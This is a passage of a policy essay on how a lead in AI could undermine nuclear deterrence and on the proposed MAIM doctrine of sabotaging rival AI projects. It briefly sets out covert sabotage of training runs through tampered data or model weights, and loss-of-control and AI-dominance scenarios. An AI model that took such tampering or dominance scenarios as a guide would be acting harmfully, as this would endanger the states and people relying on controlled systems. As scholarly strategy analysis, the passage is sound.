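North Korea is an imperfect test, though. Nobody invaded it in the half-century between the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006. China was its ally in those years, and Fearon himself notes that Seoul is dangerously exposed to its conventional missiles. Russia may be a better example. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far superior, yet the United States has limited leverage on matters over which Russia would risk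 escalation.

Nuclear weapons protect a country's territory much better than its influence abroad. As Goldstein and Salib observe, the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States could not credibly threaten nuclear war over it. A state with a large AI lead might win many such wars. If China had that lead, the United States might be unable to resist its expansion in the South China Sea but could still deter an invasion of American soil. Fearon guesses that AI would favour defenders even in conventional war, since attackers have to cross open ground under better-aimed fire. But he accepts that whoever exploits it first might seize marginal territory, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones. Countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear protector would be much worse off, because nothing comparable would stop a state leading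 in AI from conquering them.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

To escape mutual vulnerability, a state would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons on the ground and at sea, prevent the rival from ordering their use, or shoot them down in flight. Strategists call an attack that destroys every weapon a splendid first strike. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large AI lead could make such an attack practical, but even this paper describes it as extremely demanding. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and silos almost simultaneously. It would also have to beat launch on warning, the practice of firing back on sensor evidence before the enemy's warheads land.

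Small failure rates add up quickly in an attack on many targets. Suppose there are 100 targets, and the attacker's success against each is independent of its success against the others.

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average number of survivors |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 0.003% | 10 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.01 |

An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each target would therefore probably miss at least one. Under Tan's formula, an attack at those odds is worthwhile only if the prize is worth about 1.7 times the damage from retaliation. Retaliation from even one surviving target could do enormous damage, since one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

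Real failures would not be independent, and this could help the attacker. If every miss came from the same flaw in the targeting software, a 99 per cent chance against each target could mean a 99 per cent chance of destroying all of them and a 1 per cent chance of missing all of them. Missile defence would also help the attacker. Even with independent failures, if each surviving target held one missile and the attacker could shoot down nine in ten, the chance of escaping retaliation would rise from 37 to 90 per cent. But if a submarine escaped with 200 warheads, about 20 would still get through.

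The attacker would not know these percentages in advance. Fearon doubts that AI could reliably estimate the odds of an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse. A state might have a 99.9 per cent chance of success against each target and have no way to confirm it.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest targets to find. Winter-Levy explains that radar is of little use under water because seawater blocks almost all electromagnetic radiation. Searchers mostly have to listen for submarines in a noisy ocean, and submarines are so quiet that some have collided without noticing each other. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, from the magnetic disturbance of a steel hull, and from satellite radar that may pick up a submarine's wake on the surface.

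Pimpale imagines a large constellation of radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud. Other satellites would carry lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light. In clear weather, lidar could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface. The satellites would detect each submarine only occasionally, so underwater drones would have to follow it.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that drones could track missile submarines soon. The drones would have to stay quiet for long periods on little power, and sending signals through water is difficult. Even British and Chinese submarines, which pass through known narrows, would take a huge number of sensors to monitor. Navies can also jam sensors or play recordings of submarine noise. Rehman, in his Modern War Institute article, suggests that underwater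 drones could imitate a missile submarine's signature and draw searchers away. If submarines in the oceans did become easy to find, Fearon relays a suggestion that the United States could move its missile submarines to Lake Superior and Russia could move its own to Lake Baikal.

Mobile launchers, the missile-carrying trucks that Russia and China use, look more vulnerable to AI. Governments display them in parades, so there are plenty of pictures to train an image-recognition system on. The system would only have to narrow each truck's location to an area small enough for the attacker to cover with nuclear explosions.

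Defenders often have cheap countermeasures, however. Lalwani mentions dummy vehicles and netting over roads, and Winter-Levy adds that the trucks could drive faster. Crews can also choose their routes at random. As Fearon points out, AI cannot predict a general's coin toss in a closed room, because it lacks the information that determines how the coin lands.

Horowitz adds that a launcher may move in the time between a sensor finding it and a weapon arriving. The attacker Pimpale describes would shorten that time with submarine-launched missiles on low trajectories, which could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. But a truck-mounted launcher moving at 60 kilometres an hour could travel ten kilometres in those ten minutes, so the attacker would have to track it continuously and redirect the missile in flight, or destroy a very large area.

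Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that better sensors and computers cannot be relied on to end this contest. Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book, explains Geist's two reasons. First, sensors may be faulty and enemies may plant false information. An analyst needs a theory of what the enemy is doing to decide which data to ignore, and more data of the same doubtful quality cannot establish that theory. The second reason comes from theoretical computer science. Many different arrangements of forces could produce the same readings. Extra readings rule some of them out, but they can also increase the necessary computation faster than anyone can add computing power, so the calculation could take far longer than the minutes a commander has.

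Lin admires the argument but notes that it applies to the worst possible cases, and real battlefields may be easier. Computers can also find approximate answers to many problems they cannot solve exactly. Winter-Levy, too, hesitates to say that very advanced AI could not find nuclear forces.

An approximate solution is much less useful for a disarming strike than for most military problems. An ordinary commander can benefit from finding most of the enemy's tanks, but a state planning a disarming first strike has to find every submarine. Defenders can also make the search harder by adding decoys. Lin thinks they have the advantage because they know their own forces and can test countermeasures on them, while the attacker has to guess. For this reason, Geist expects AI to be most useful to the defender. His argument is a persuasive warning against assuming that enough computing power will reveal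 everything, but it does not prove that a particular country's forces will stay hidden.

### Disabling the command system

A state that cannot find its rival's weapons might try to stop the launch order from reaching them. American nuclear command relies on more than 150 separate systems, according to Lalwani, including satellites, radars, aircraft and communications networks. AI might help an attacker track command aircraft or vehicles, but not destroy a bunker 700 metres underground, whose location may already be known.

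Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to make a difference. An intruder might blind early-warning systems or delay orders long enough for other weapons to arrive. Pimpale thinks attackers are unlikely to gain full control of a launch-on-warning system, but could use software flaws found by AI to confuse its operators or make them doubt what they see.

Fearon proposes isolating the most important systems from outside networks and protecting the remaining radio links with encryption and random codes printed on paper. States can also run several networks on different software. An attacker cannot test malicious code on the real system without revealing it, and the longer the code stays there, the more likely the defender is to find it. Disabling communications only delays retaliation unless the attacker also destroys the weapons. British submarines carry a letter from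 the prime minister that may tell the crew to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed, and Russia's Perimeter system serves a similar purpose.

The people who control nuclear weapons are a weaker point than the cables. Fearon asks what would happen if AI could brainwash or blackmail the officers who run an isolated system, or the country's leaders, and says he has no good answer. Solving alignment would not rule out this possibility. Fearon adds that a state with this power over other people would create problems much larger than the loss of nuclear deterrence.

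### Missile defence and the falling cost of weapons

Missile defence has less than half an hour to find, track and hit objects that travel through space at 20 times the speed of sound. AI could help predict trajectories and tell warheads from decoys. But according to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's long-range missiles, though not Russia's. Attackers can use more decoys, which are much cheaper than interceptors, or missiles that change direction in flight.

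They can also avoid missiles altogether. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross oceans by itself. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory before a war. He notes that drug traffickers get large shipments past border controls and that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. AI might improve border searches, but a government that relied on them would again have to find every device.

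Pimpale thinks most of these obstacles are matters of cost, and that AI could change the cost. He relies on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to neutralise each weapon the other side adds. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so adding missiles is cheaper than intercepting them. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, the advantage would reverse. The leader could then afford the satellites, the underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, an idea the United States dropped in the 1990s because of its cost. The weaker state could build more silos and submarines, but each might cost more to build than the leader would spend to defeat it.

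The example requires the interceptor's cost to fall a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, but Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware only about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor down only to the price of the missile, and the decoys would still be cheaper.

Free engineering alone would not cut costs even tenfold. Pimpale cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and another 21 or 22 per cent on administration and sales. If AI did all this work for nothing, total costs would fall only to between a third and a half of their present level. The rest of the reduction would have to come from production. Pimpale has reason to expect savings there, since a device that helps a satellite orient itself can cost more than $100,000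 although its parts cost a few thousand. He expects larger savings on military equipment because paperwork and security clearances add heavily to its cost. His forecast is therefore possible, but it depends on AI transforming manufacturing and on the rival having nothing similar.

### How long a lead would have to last

Both sides would need time to turn better AI into better forces. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that work on the first of America's Columbia-class missile submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If AI greatly accelerated science, a rival might discover weaknesses in a state's deterrent faster than the state could repair them. The paper nevertheless argues that constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, though it would risk an arms race.

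An attacker would face delays too. AI might design a superb drone swarm in an afternoon, but Fearon points out that the attacker would still have to build the factories, make thousands of production decisions and train its armed forces to use the swarm. A fleet of satellites or interceptors would also be visible long before it was ready. The defender could respond with measures such as decoys and netting, which would take much less time than building a new submarine.

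Winter-Levy is more worried about an advance that changes only how a state analyses data it already has, because rivals might not notice it and so would have no reason to respond. The US Navy held a temporary advantage between the 1960s and the 1980s, when it was better at tracking Soviet submarines than people commonly recognise, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Even then, it never came close to being able to destroy all the submarines at once. A very rapid improvement in AI could open a wider gap, and Lalwani says it could really change the assessment of deterrence. Horowitz bases his doubts about counterforce, meaning attacks on the other side's nuclear forces, on what experts currently expect of AI, batteries and communications, and he thinks the danger would grow if these advanced faster.

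Pimpale and the sceptics disagree largely about the size and length of one state's lead in AI. A lead of a few months might produce better intelligence, but almost certainly not a worldwide network of satellites, drones and interceptors. If one state kept a lead of several years while AI did most of its engineering, Pimpale's scenario would be much more plausible.

### What would count as a decisive advantage

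In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of his argument, Pimpale says that a state has a decisive strategic advantage if it can disable all other nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage. This makes the concept more precise, but leaders may disagree about what damage is acceptable.

Winter-Levy describes a long dispute over the value of a strike that destroys most but not all of an enemy's weapons. Most academic deterrence theorists see little value in one that leaves even a tenth of them. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On this view, AI could give a state more bargaining power without making a splendid first strike possible, because its threats to escalate would become more believable and it could bid higher in Fearon's auction.

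Even a state that could perfectly disarm a rival might not be able to control it politically. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to prevent the Soviet Union from getting its own. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to public opinion and to reluctance to start another war. He also notes that the United States lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite overwhelming technological superiority.

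These precedents offer only limited reassurance. The early American arsenal was small and could not easily have disarmed the Soviet Union or allowed the United States to occupy it. Vietnam and Afghanistan were hard to control partly because an occupier needs many loyal soldiers and officials, and aligned AI might be able to replace some of them. Pimpale also thinks the moral barrier to a first strike could weaken. Modern missiles are accurate enough to destroy silos with much smaller warheads, so an attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions. The American monopoly shows that a state may decline to use a great advantage, but we cannot safely assume that every future leader will do the same.

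### What leaders might believe

A government can react without proof that its deterrent is failing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that the mere impression that an adversary can locate a state's nuclear forces could undermine deterrence. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders expect from AI than on what it can do. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it thinks a rival is about to neutralise its arsenal.

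False beliefs could be hard to correct. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. According to Rehman, some senior American officials refused to believe it until they saw more evidence. He expects that nothing like those filters will reveal when a rival has built superintelligence. Because of this kind of uncertainty, Sarah Kreps concludes that a faster, more open race might be safer than a long period in which nobody knows what the others have. But her proposal depends on openness, and a state that had learned to find its rival's submarines would have a strong reason to hide it.

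The need for secrecy would also limit what a state could demand after finding its rival's submarines. If the rival doubted that they had been found, the state could prove it by revealing where they were, but the rival would then move them and look for the weakness that had given them away. An ability to find hidden forces is therefore more useful for a surprise attack than for open threats.

Launching that attack would require extraordinary confidence. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. Solving alignment would remove the worry that the system was trying to deceive him, but it would not establish whether a satellite had seen a missile launcher or a dummy. An aligned system could give an honest estimate of its uncertainty, which should make a mistaken attack less likely. But a leader who relied on the system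 for everything else might largely ignore its caveats.

Horowitz describes how trust in a technology may change over time. At first people often expect too much of it and stop checking for errors. Accidents and disappointments can then make them trust it too little, even as it improves, until experience brings their expectations into line with its performance. He considers the early period the most dangerous for nuclear stability, because leaders who trust AI surveillance too much may take more chances in a crisis. He offers this as a conceptual model and acknowledges that there is too little experience of AI in nuclear forces to test it.

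Fearon thinks a planned attack out of the blue is unlikely, since few leaders would see enough benefit to justify the risk. He worries more about an intense crisis, in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Rehman thinks uncertainty encourages states to build more weapons and spy more aggressively, but may also discourage a first strike, because the attacker cannot be sure what it has missed.

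The precautions states take could themselves be dangerous. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and submarines that communicate less are harder to control. Goldstein and Salib mention that a president might authorize more officers to launch in case an attack killed the leadership. Some states might adopt automatic launch systems, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests could appeal to weaker powers that are losing ground. Horowitz expects that states confident in their second-strike forces will take fewer risks with AI, while countries that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, will be more tempted by automation. A large AI lead could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if it never gave the leading state a way to win one.

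## Deterring a rival's AI project by threatening sabotage

A state that expects a rival's AI to make its nuclear forces useless has a reason to act while those forces still work. It might bomb the rival's data centres. This would be a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, rather than a pre-emptive one, which forestalls an attack that seems imminent. Or the state might threaten sabotage and hope that the threat alone deters the rival. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the best-known plan for deterring an AI project, relies on such threats.

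### Why a declining state might attack early

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that leaves each better off than fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why they sometimes fail. If power is about to shift quickly and by a large amount, the state that is gaining power cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. Powell finds this commitment problem behind preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks, and fights over places such as the Golan Heights, which give whoever holds them an advantage in the next dispute.

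In an invented example, two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of ten periods, or 10 in all. If the declining state goes to war now, it has an even chance of winning everything but loses 1 in the fighting, so war is worth (0.5 × 10) − 1 = 4 to it. Next period, its chance of winning will drop to about 16 per cent. A war over the remaining nine periods would then be worth only about 0.45 to it, or 0.05 per period, and the rising state will have no reason to concede more than that. The rising state can offer all of today's prize, but the declining state will not believe a promise of more than 0.05 per period after that. Waiting therefore yields at most 1 + (9 × 0.05) = 1.45, so the declining state attacks because war now is worth 4.

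If war also costs the rising state 1, it too expects 4 from fighting, so both states would prefer an equal split, which would give each of them 5. But both know in advance that the rising state will do better by breaking that agreement once it is stronger.

A slower shift need not lead to war. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning fell only from 50 to 45 per cent. A war next period would still be worth (0.45 × 9) − 1 = 3.05 to it. Adding the whole of today's prize brings the total to 4.05, slightly better than attacking now. The rising state could therefore keep the peace by conceding today's prize, and could go on making such concessions if the balance kept shifting by five points each period.

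Nuclear weapons increase the losses a state would expect from war. If attacking a nuclear-armed rival would mean losses of 20, war is worth 5 − 20 = −15, and waiting is better even if the declining state gets nothing after today. With these numbers, attacking is worse than waiting once the losses exceed 4. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021), which builds on Powell's model, states the general result that when a large shift is coming, peace holds only if the declining state's losses from war would be large enough.

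However, some governments may expect defeat in an AI race to be worse than getting nothing. If a state expected a payoff of −2 in each later period under domination, waiting would be worth 1 − 18 = −17, slightly worse than even a nuclear war. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, the AI policy researcher Oscar Delaney considers this kind of fear reasonable and estimates a more than 50% chance that a country with sole possession of superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Nobody could then hold that country to a treaty it had signed earlier. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes near-total disempowerment for China as either the Communist Party losing power or the country ceasing to be a great power. Chinese leaders would dread both, but it is not obvious that they would prefer a nuclear war.

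Sabotage appeals to a state in this position because it would lose much less than in a war. A cyberattack that stalled the rival's project might keep the two states evenly matched, as long as the rival did not respond by starting a war.

### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They predict that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, and that states will threaten sabotage because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. They advise governments to organise these threats to deter a bid for dominance without setting off a war.

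Each state would start by spying on the other's AI projects. It would count chips, track data centre construction, estimate compute and watch what leading scientists were doing. Above all, it would look for an "intelligence recursion". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) uses this term for AI research that AI systems carry out entirely by themselves, with each generation designing the next. The paper calls this the most plausible route to dominance, because it could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close.

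A state that detected a recursion would respond in steps, starting with covert sabotage. Insiders might tamper with training data or model weights, or hackers might degrade a training run so that the finished system performed badly. If that failed, the state could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or on nearby power plants. It could then bomb the data centre, though Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that this would be necessary. As a last resort, the state could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

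Several measures are meant to stop states from escalating by mistake. Governments would discuss in advance which activities would provoke which response. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that a rival might see as preparation for a bid for dominance. They would also let each other check, eventually with AI-assisted inspections, that a data centre was serving only ordinary customers. Hendrycks and Khoja think a minimal version could work without a treaty, and hope it would hold for some years, until states could agree on something easier to verify.

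### Punishing development instead of use

Under nuclear deterrence, a state faces retaliation after it uses a weapon. Everybody can see the attack, and the victim does not have to predict what its enemy will be able to do next year. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would instead punish a state for developing a technology, before it has harmed anyone. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, therefore objects to the comparison with mutual assured destruction. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that the Cold War did not become a direct war between the superpowers because neither could gain by striking first, and that MAIM would make striking first a policy.

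Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two arrangements work differently. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme and reject criticism that judges it as a system of retaliation. MAIM does not require second-strike capability, or even that the victim know who attacked, since an unexplained malfunction stops a project just as well.

But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with when its nuclear sites were attacked, while both leading AI powers have large nuclear arsenals. A closer match is the American nuclear monopoly of the late 1940s, when the rival was another great power, the Soviet Union, and the United States did not attack its nuclear program.

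MAIM also threatens the offender with a much smaller loss than nuclear deterrence does. A state that starts a nuclear war may lose its cities, which would outweigh anything it could hope to gain, but one that ignores a MAIM threat may lose only its AI project. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary on the proposal, points out that the state would lose about as much by giving up the project voluntarily. A government that expects to end up without superintelligence either way might as well try to build it, since the sabotage could fail.

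Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a government that refuses to stop. Such a government would have to divert money and effort from research to protecting its project. If it kept going despite repeated warnings and refused to negotiate, other states would have clearer evidence of its intentions. The threat might also push it towards slower methods than a recursion. These effects are real, but depend on how well the sabotage works. Strategists call a threat of this kind deterrence by denial, because it persuades a rival that an attempt will fail, not that success will be severely punished. Nuclear deterrence can survive much doubt about whether the other side would retaliate, because the punishment would be so severe. MAIM's threat loses much of its force if the sabotage looks unreliable.

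### The problem of seeing a bid for dominance

David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, the point at which the threatened response begins. The rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor the line and explain clearly where it is. A red line at the use of a nuclear weapon meets all three. A state can't destroy a city with a nuclear bomb without detonating it, and everybody would notice the explosion.

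Developing nuclear weapons leaves physical evidence, such as the radioactive particles from the Soviet test of 1949, whereas an AI developer can test a system inside a building without releasing anything. But filters caught those particles only after the Soviet Union had built a bomb, when it was too late to prevent it. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires equally good evidence while the rival is still developing its system.

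In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that states could track a rival's AI progress well enough for this kind of deterrence. One is that chips, data centres and compute, which spies can count from outside, may be poor measures of progress, because a better algorithm or a more efficient way to learn from data may matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having spent considerably less than American companies spent on their leading models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them, although China's AI industry was already a priority for American intelligence.

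Progress may also be too fast for spies to detect in time. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario in which an AI system becomes superintelligent within minutes, hours or days. Abecassis worries about a recursion that takes days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave room for sabotage. If those projections are wrong, they think states could agree on an earlier red line. But an earlier line would prohibit more ordinary research, and states would be less willing to accept it.

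The third problem Arnold raises is the number of places to watch. He counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some with several sites, and more in allied countries. He thinks monitoring rivals is easier for China for now, because security at Western companies is lax and open societies are easier to infiltrate. Chinese companies publish many of their models, which gives outsiders some idea of what those companies can do, but not of what they have kept back.

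Spying on a rival's AI project could make matters worse. An agent who can report on the rival's progress can often steal the work too, so the rival cannot easily tell monitoring from an attempt to overtake it. Each state would also have a reason to understate its progress to avoid sabotage. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some espionage because it helped each keep track of the other's forces. Arnold doubts that AI rivals would be as tolerant of spies who might steal the technology itself.

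These weaknesses could lead a state to miss a real bid for dominance or to attack a harmless project. In Arnold's example, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. Such false alarms could outnumber correct warnings. Suppose an intelligence service assesses 1,000 of a rival's projects, 10 of which are real bids for dominance. If it recognises nine of the 10 but raises false alarms about 99 of the other 990, only nine of its 108 warnings, or one in 12, are correct.

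A cautious government would not go to war on such evidence, but MAIM is meant for governments that fear domination. If a government thinks domination would be 20 times as bad as the conflict an attack would start, it will attack whenever it puts the chance of a real bid above one in 20. It would therefore act on the service's warnings even though 11 out of 12 were mistaken, because a one in 12 chance is above that threshold. Better intelligence would help, and so would a milder first response, because mild sabotage does less harm than a missile strike if the warning turns out to be wrong. This is a good argument for the escalation ladder, provided the victim does not respond to mild sabotage as if it were a serious attack.

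Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. States can begin with a vague line and clarify it through talks. If that fails, a limited attack can show that the rival has gone too far.

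The comparison has a weakness, though, because the state making the threat might not know whether a recursion was under way. If the power failed across the United States, the government would know that something terrible had happened, even if it did not know who was responsible. Abecassis uses the example of Taiwan, where the United States deliberately leaves its response uncertain but could hardly miss a large-scale Chinese invasion. In both cases the ambiguity is mainly about the response. With a recursion, even people inside the company may not see a clear point where it begins. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that the early stages of self-reinforcing progress may have arrived already, given how much AI engineering now depends on AI coding agents.

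### Whether states could carry out the threat

Mazarr repeats the RAND commentary's judgement that the basic threat is not credible. He writes that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think the targets are unusually exposed. Frontier development depends on hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Many laboratories are poorly protected against a determined intelligence service, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and slow a developer down.

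The two sides have different kinds of sabotage in mind. Destroying a country's whole AI industry would mean attacking hundreds of sites, and the victim would surely regard it as war. Delaying one large training run might require only a successful intrusion at one company. MAIM's early steps are therefore more credible threats than its later ones, but they achieve less. A developer that recovers in three months can try again with better security, so the saboteur would have to keep succeeding for years.

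Threatening sabotage could lead to a dangerous race between sabotage and defence. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left. A state would then have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a nuclear power. Rehman and colleagues add that a project which reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to block it. That would encourage each side to finish its own project quickly and to attack its rival's early. They describe the likely result as a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

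Hendrycks and Khoja say such criticism blames MAIM for dangers that come from racing to superintelligence. Poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments even if no one had proposed MAIM. Russia, for instance, has a weak AI industry and might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They also reject Rehman and colleagues' description of MAIM as unilateral and coercive, because they regard the bid for dominance as the aggression and sabotage as self-defence.

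MAIM's proponents are right that abandoning it would not remove the motive for sabotage, but governments still have to decide whether announcing the threat would reduce the danger. An announcement can prevent misunderstanding, but it can also convince a rival that an attack is coming and give its armed forces a reason to prepare one of their own.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether states should protect their data centres. Under MAIM, states should leave the centres exposed. Mazarr wants states to hide, disperse and defend their AI infrastructure, and to promise not to attack each other's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also argues for making the AI industry more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve little. Mueller co-wrote the RAND commentary.

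Nuclear history supports both positions, because nuclear strategists treated weapons and cities differently. Protecting missiles in silos or submarines generally helped stability, since it made a first strike less attractive. Protecting cities could harm stability, since a state that no longer feared retaliation might be tempted to attack, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences. A data centre resembles a city in that it supports hospitals, banks and armed forces, and its owner would suffer if it were destroyed, but it also resembles a silo because it may be where a decisive weapon gets built. Defending data centres makes sense if the greater danger is a surprise attack on a country's economy, but leaving them vulnerable may be safer if the greater danger is one state's sudden rise to dominance.

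Mazarr's preference follows from his view that superintelligence will emerge unevenly, through many small steps, none of which will give one state complete control. In Powell's terms, this is a slow shift in power, which states can survive by bargaining. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to produce a fast shift. If Mazarr is right about the pace, MAIM would add danger for little benefit. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, states would be under pressure to break the promises of restraint Mazarr favors just when those promises mattered most.

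### When leaders would be likely to attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash (2025) analysed three scenarios and concluded that preventive war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings.

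The newsletter Import AI lists the study's four main variables: the kind of power shift that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The danger is greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. Import AI concludes that people who persuade governments that AI will transform the world may help them prepare for it, but may also make an attack seem worthwhile.

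The finding about monopolies matters for MAIM, which is mainly a threat by the state that is behind. That state would have to attack a rival with stronger AI and a working nuclear arsenal, probably on uncertain evidence. A state that already had AGI would know that AGI was possible and what it could do, and could use it to find weaknesses in a rival's project and defend itself against retaliation. Powell's logic applies to this state too, since a monopolist expects its relative power to decline once others catch up. MAIM offers little protection against such a state, because a threat to sabotage its project loses most of its deterrent effect once the project is finished.

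*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives reasons why a preventive war may never come. Officials with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a programme, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. But the paper also cites the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles. According to the paper, a government would be most likely to take a similar risk if its rival's systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly. A crisis might also start in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status is already in dispute.

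Neither government seems close to such a decision. Mazarr writes that American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay ahead, while most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model. Governments also have some control over the risk through the fourth variable. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a leading state might keep its rivals from starting a preventive war merely by making them more confident that it would not trample them.

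### MAIM without the fear of losing control

Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons why a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival. The rival might lose control of it, or might keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. Solving alignment would remove only the first reason, so states would still have a motive for sabotage.

The threat of sabotage might slow a race even if fear of a shared disaster had not. In Tan's model, a large enough penalty on the side that deploys an unsafe system can make it wait. Tan means liability for accidents, which would have little purpose if alignment were solved. Sabotage also penalizes only one side, but a state could threaten it even against a perfectly safe system.

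Fewer states would support a threat to sabotage a rival's AI project if the AI were aligned. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even a state's allies would be gravely concerned if it began a recursion, because a loss of control would endanger them too. With aligned AI, Britain would have much less reason to object to an American recursion, and might expect to benefit from it. China would still object, but it could justify sabotage only as protecting itself or the balance of power from a rival, and no longer as protecting humanity from uncontrolled AI. That might be a good reason, but it would be harder to explain to the public if the laboratory attacked was also developing cancer drugs.

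The threatened state would also be more reluctant to stop, since it would be giving up a system it could rely on. Rehman and colleagues' objection that a state loses as much by stopping as by being sabotaged would then be stronger, because the state could gain more by evading sabotage.

Solving alignment would also weaken the case for using recursion as the red line. Any recursion is alarming if it could lead to loss of control, whoever starts it. Without that danger, a recursion threatens other states mainly if it gives one state a large lead. The IAPS analysis argues that no particular level of capability would automatically bring American supremacy, since China would probably keep its independence if its systems stayed nearly as good as American ones. Two rivals with aligned AI could therefore both automate their research without threatening each other's survival, as long as neither got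 far ahead. But a red line based on the size of a lead would be even harder to monitor than one based on recursion, because each government would have to measure its rival's progress against its own, and both would have reasons to conceal theirs.

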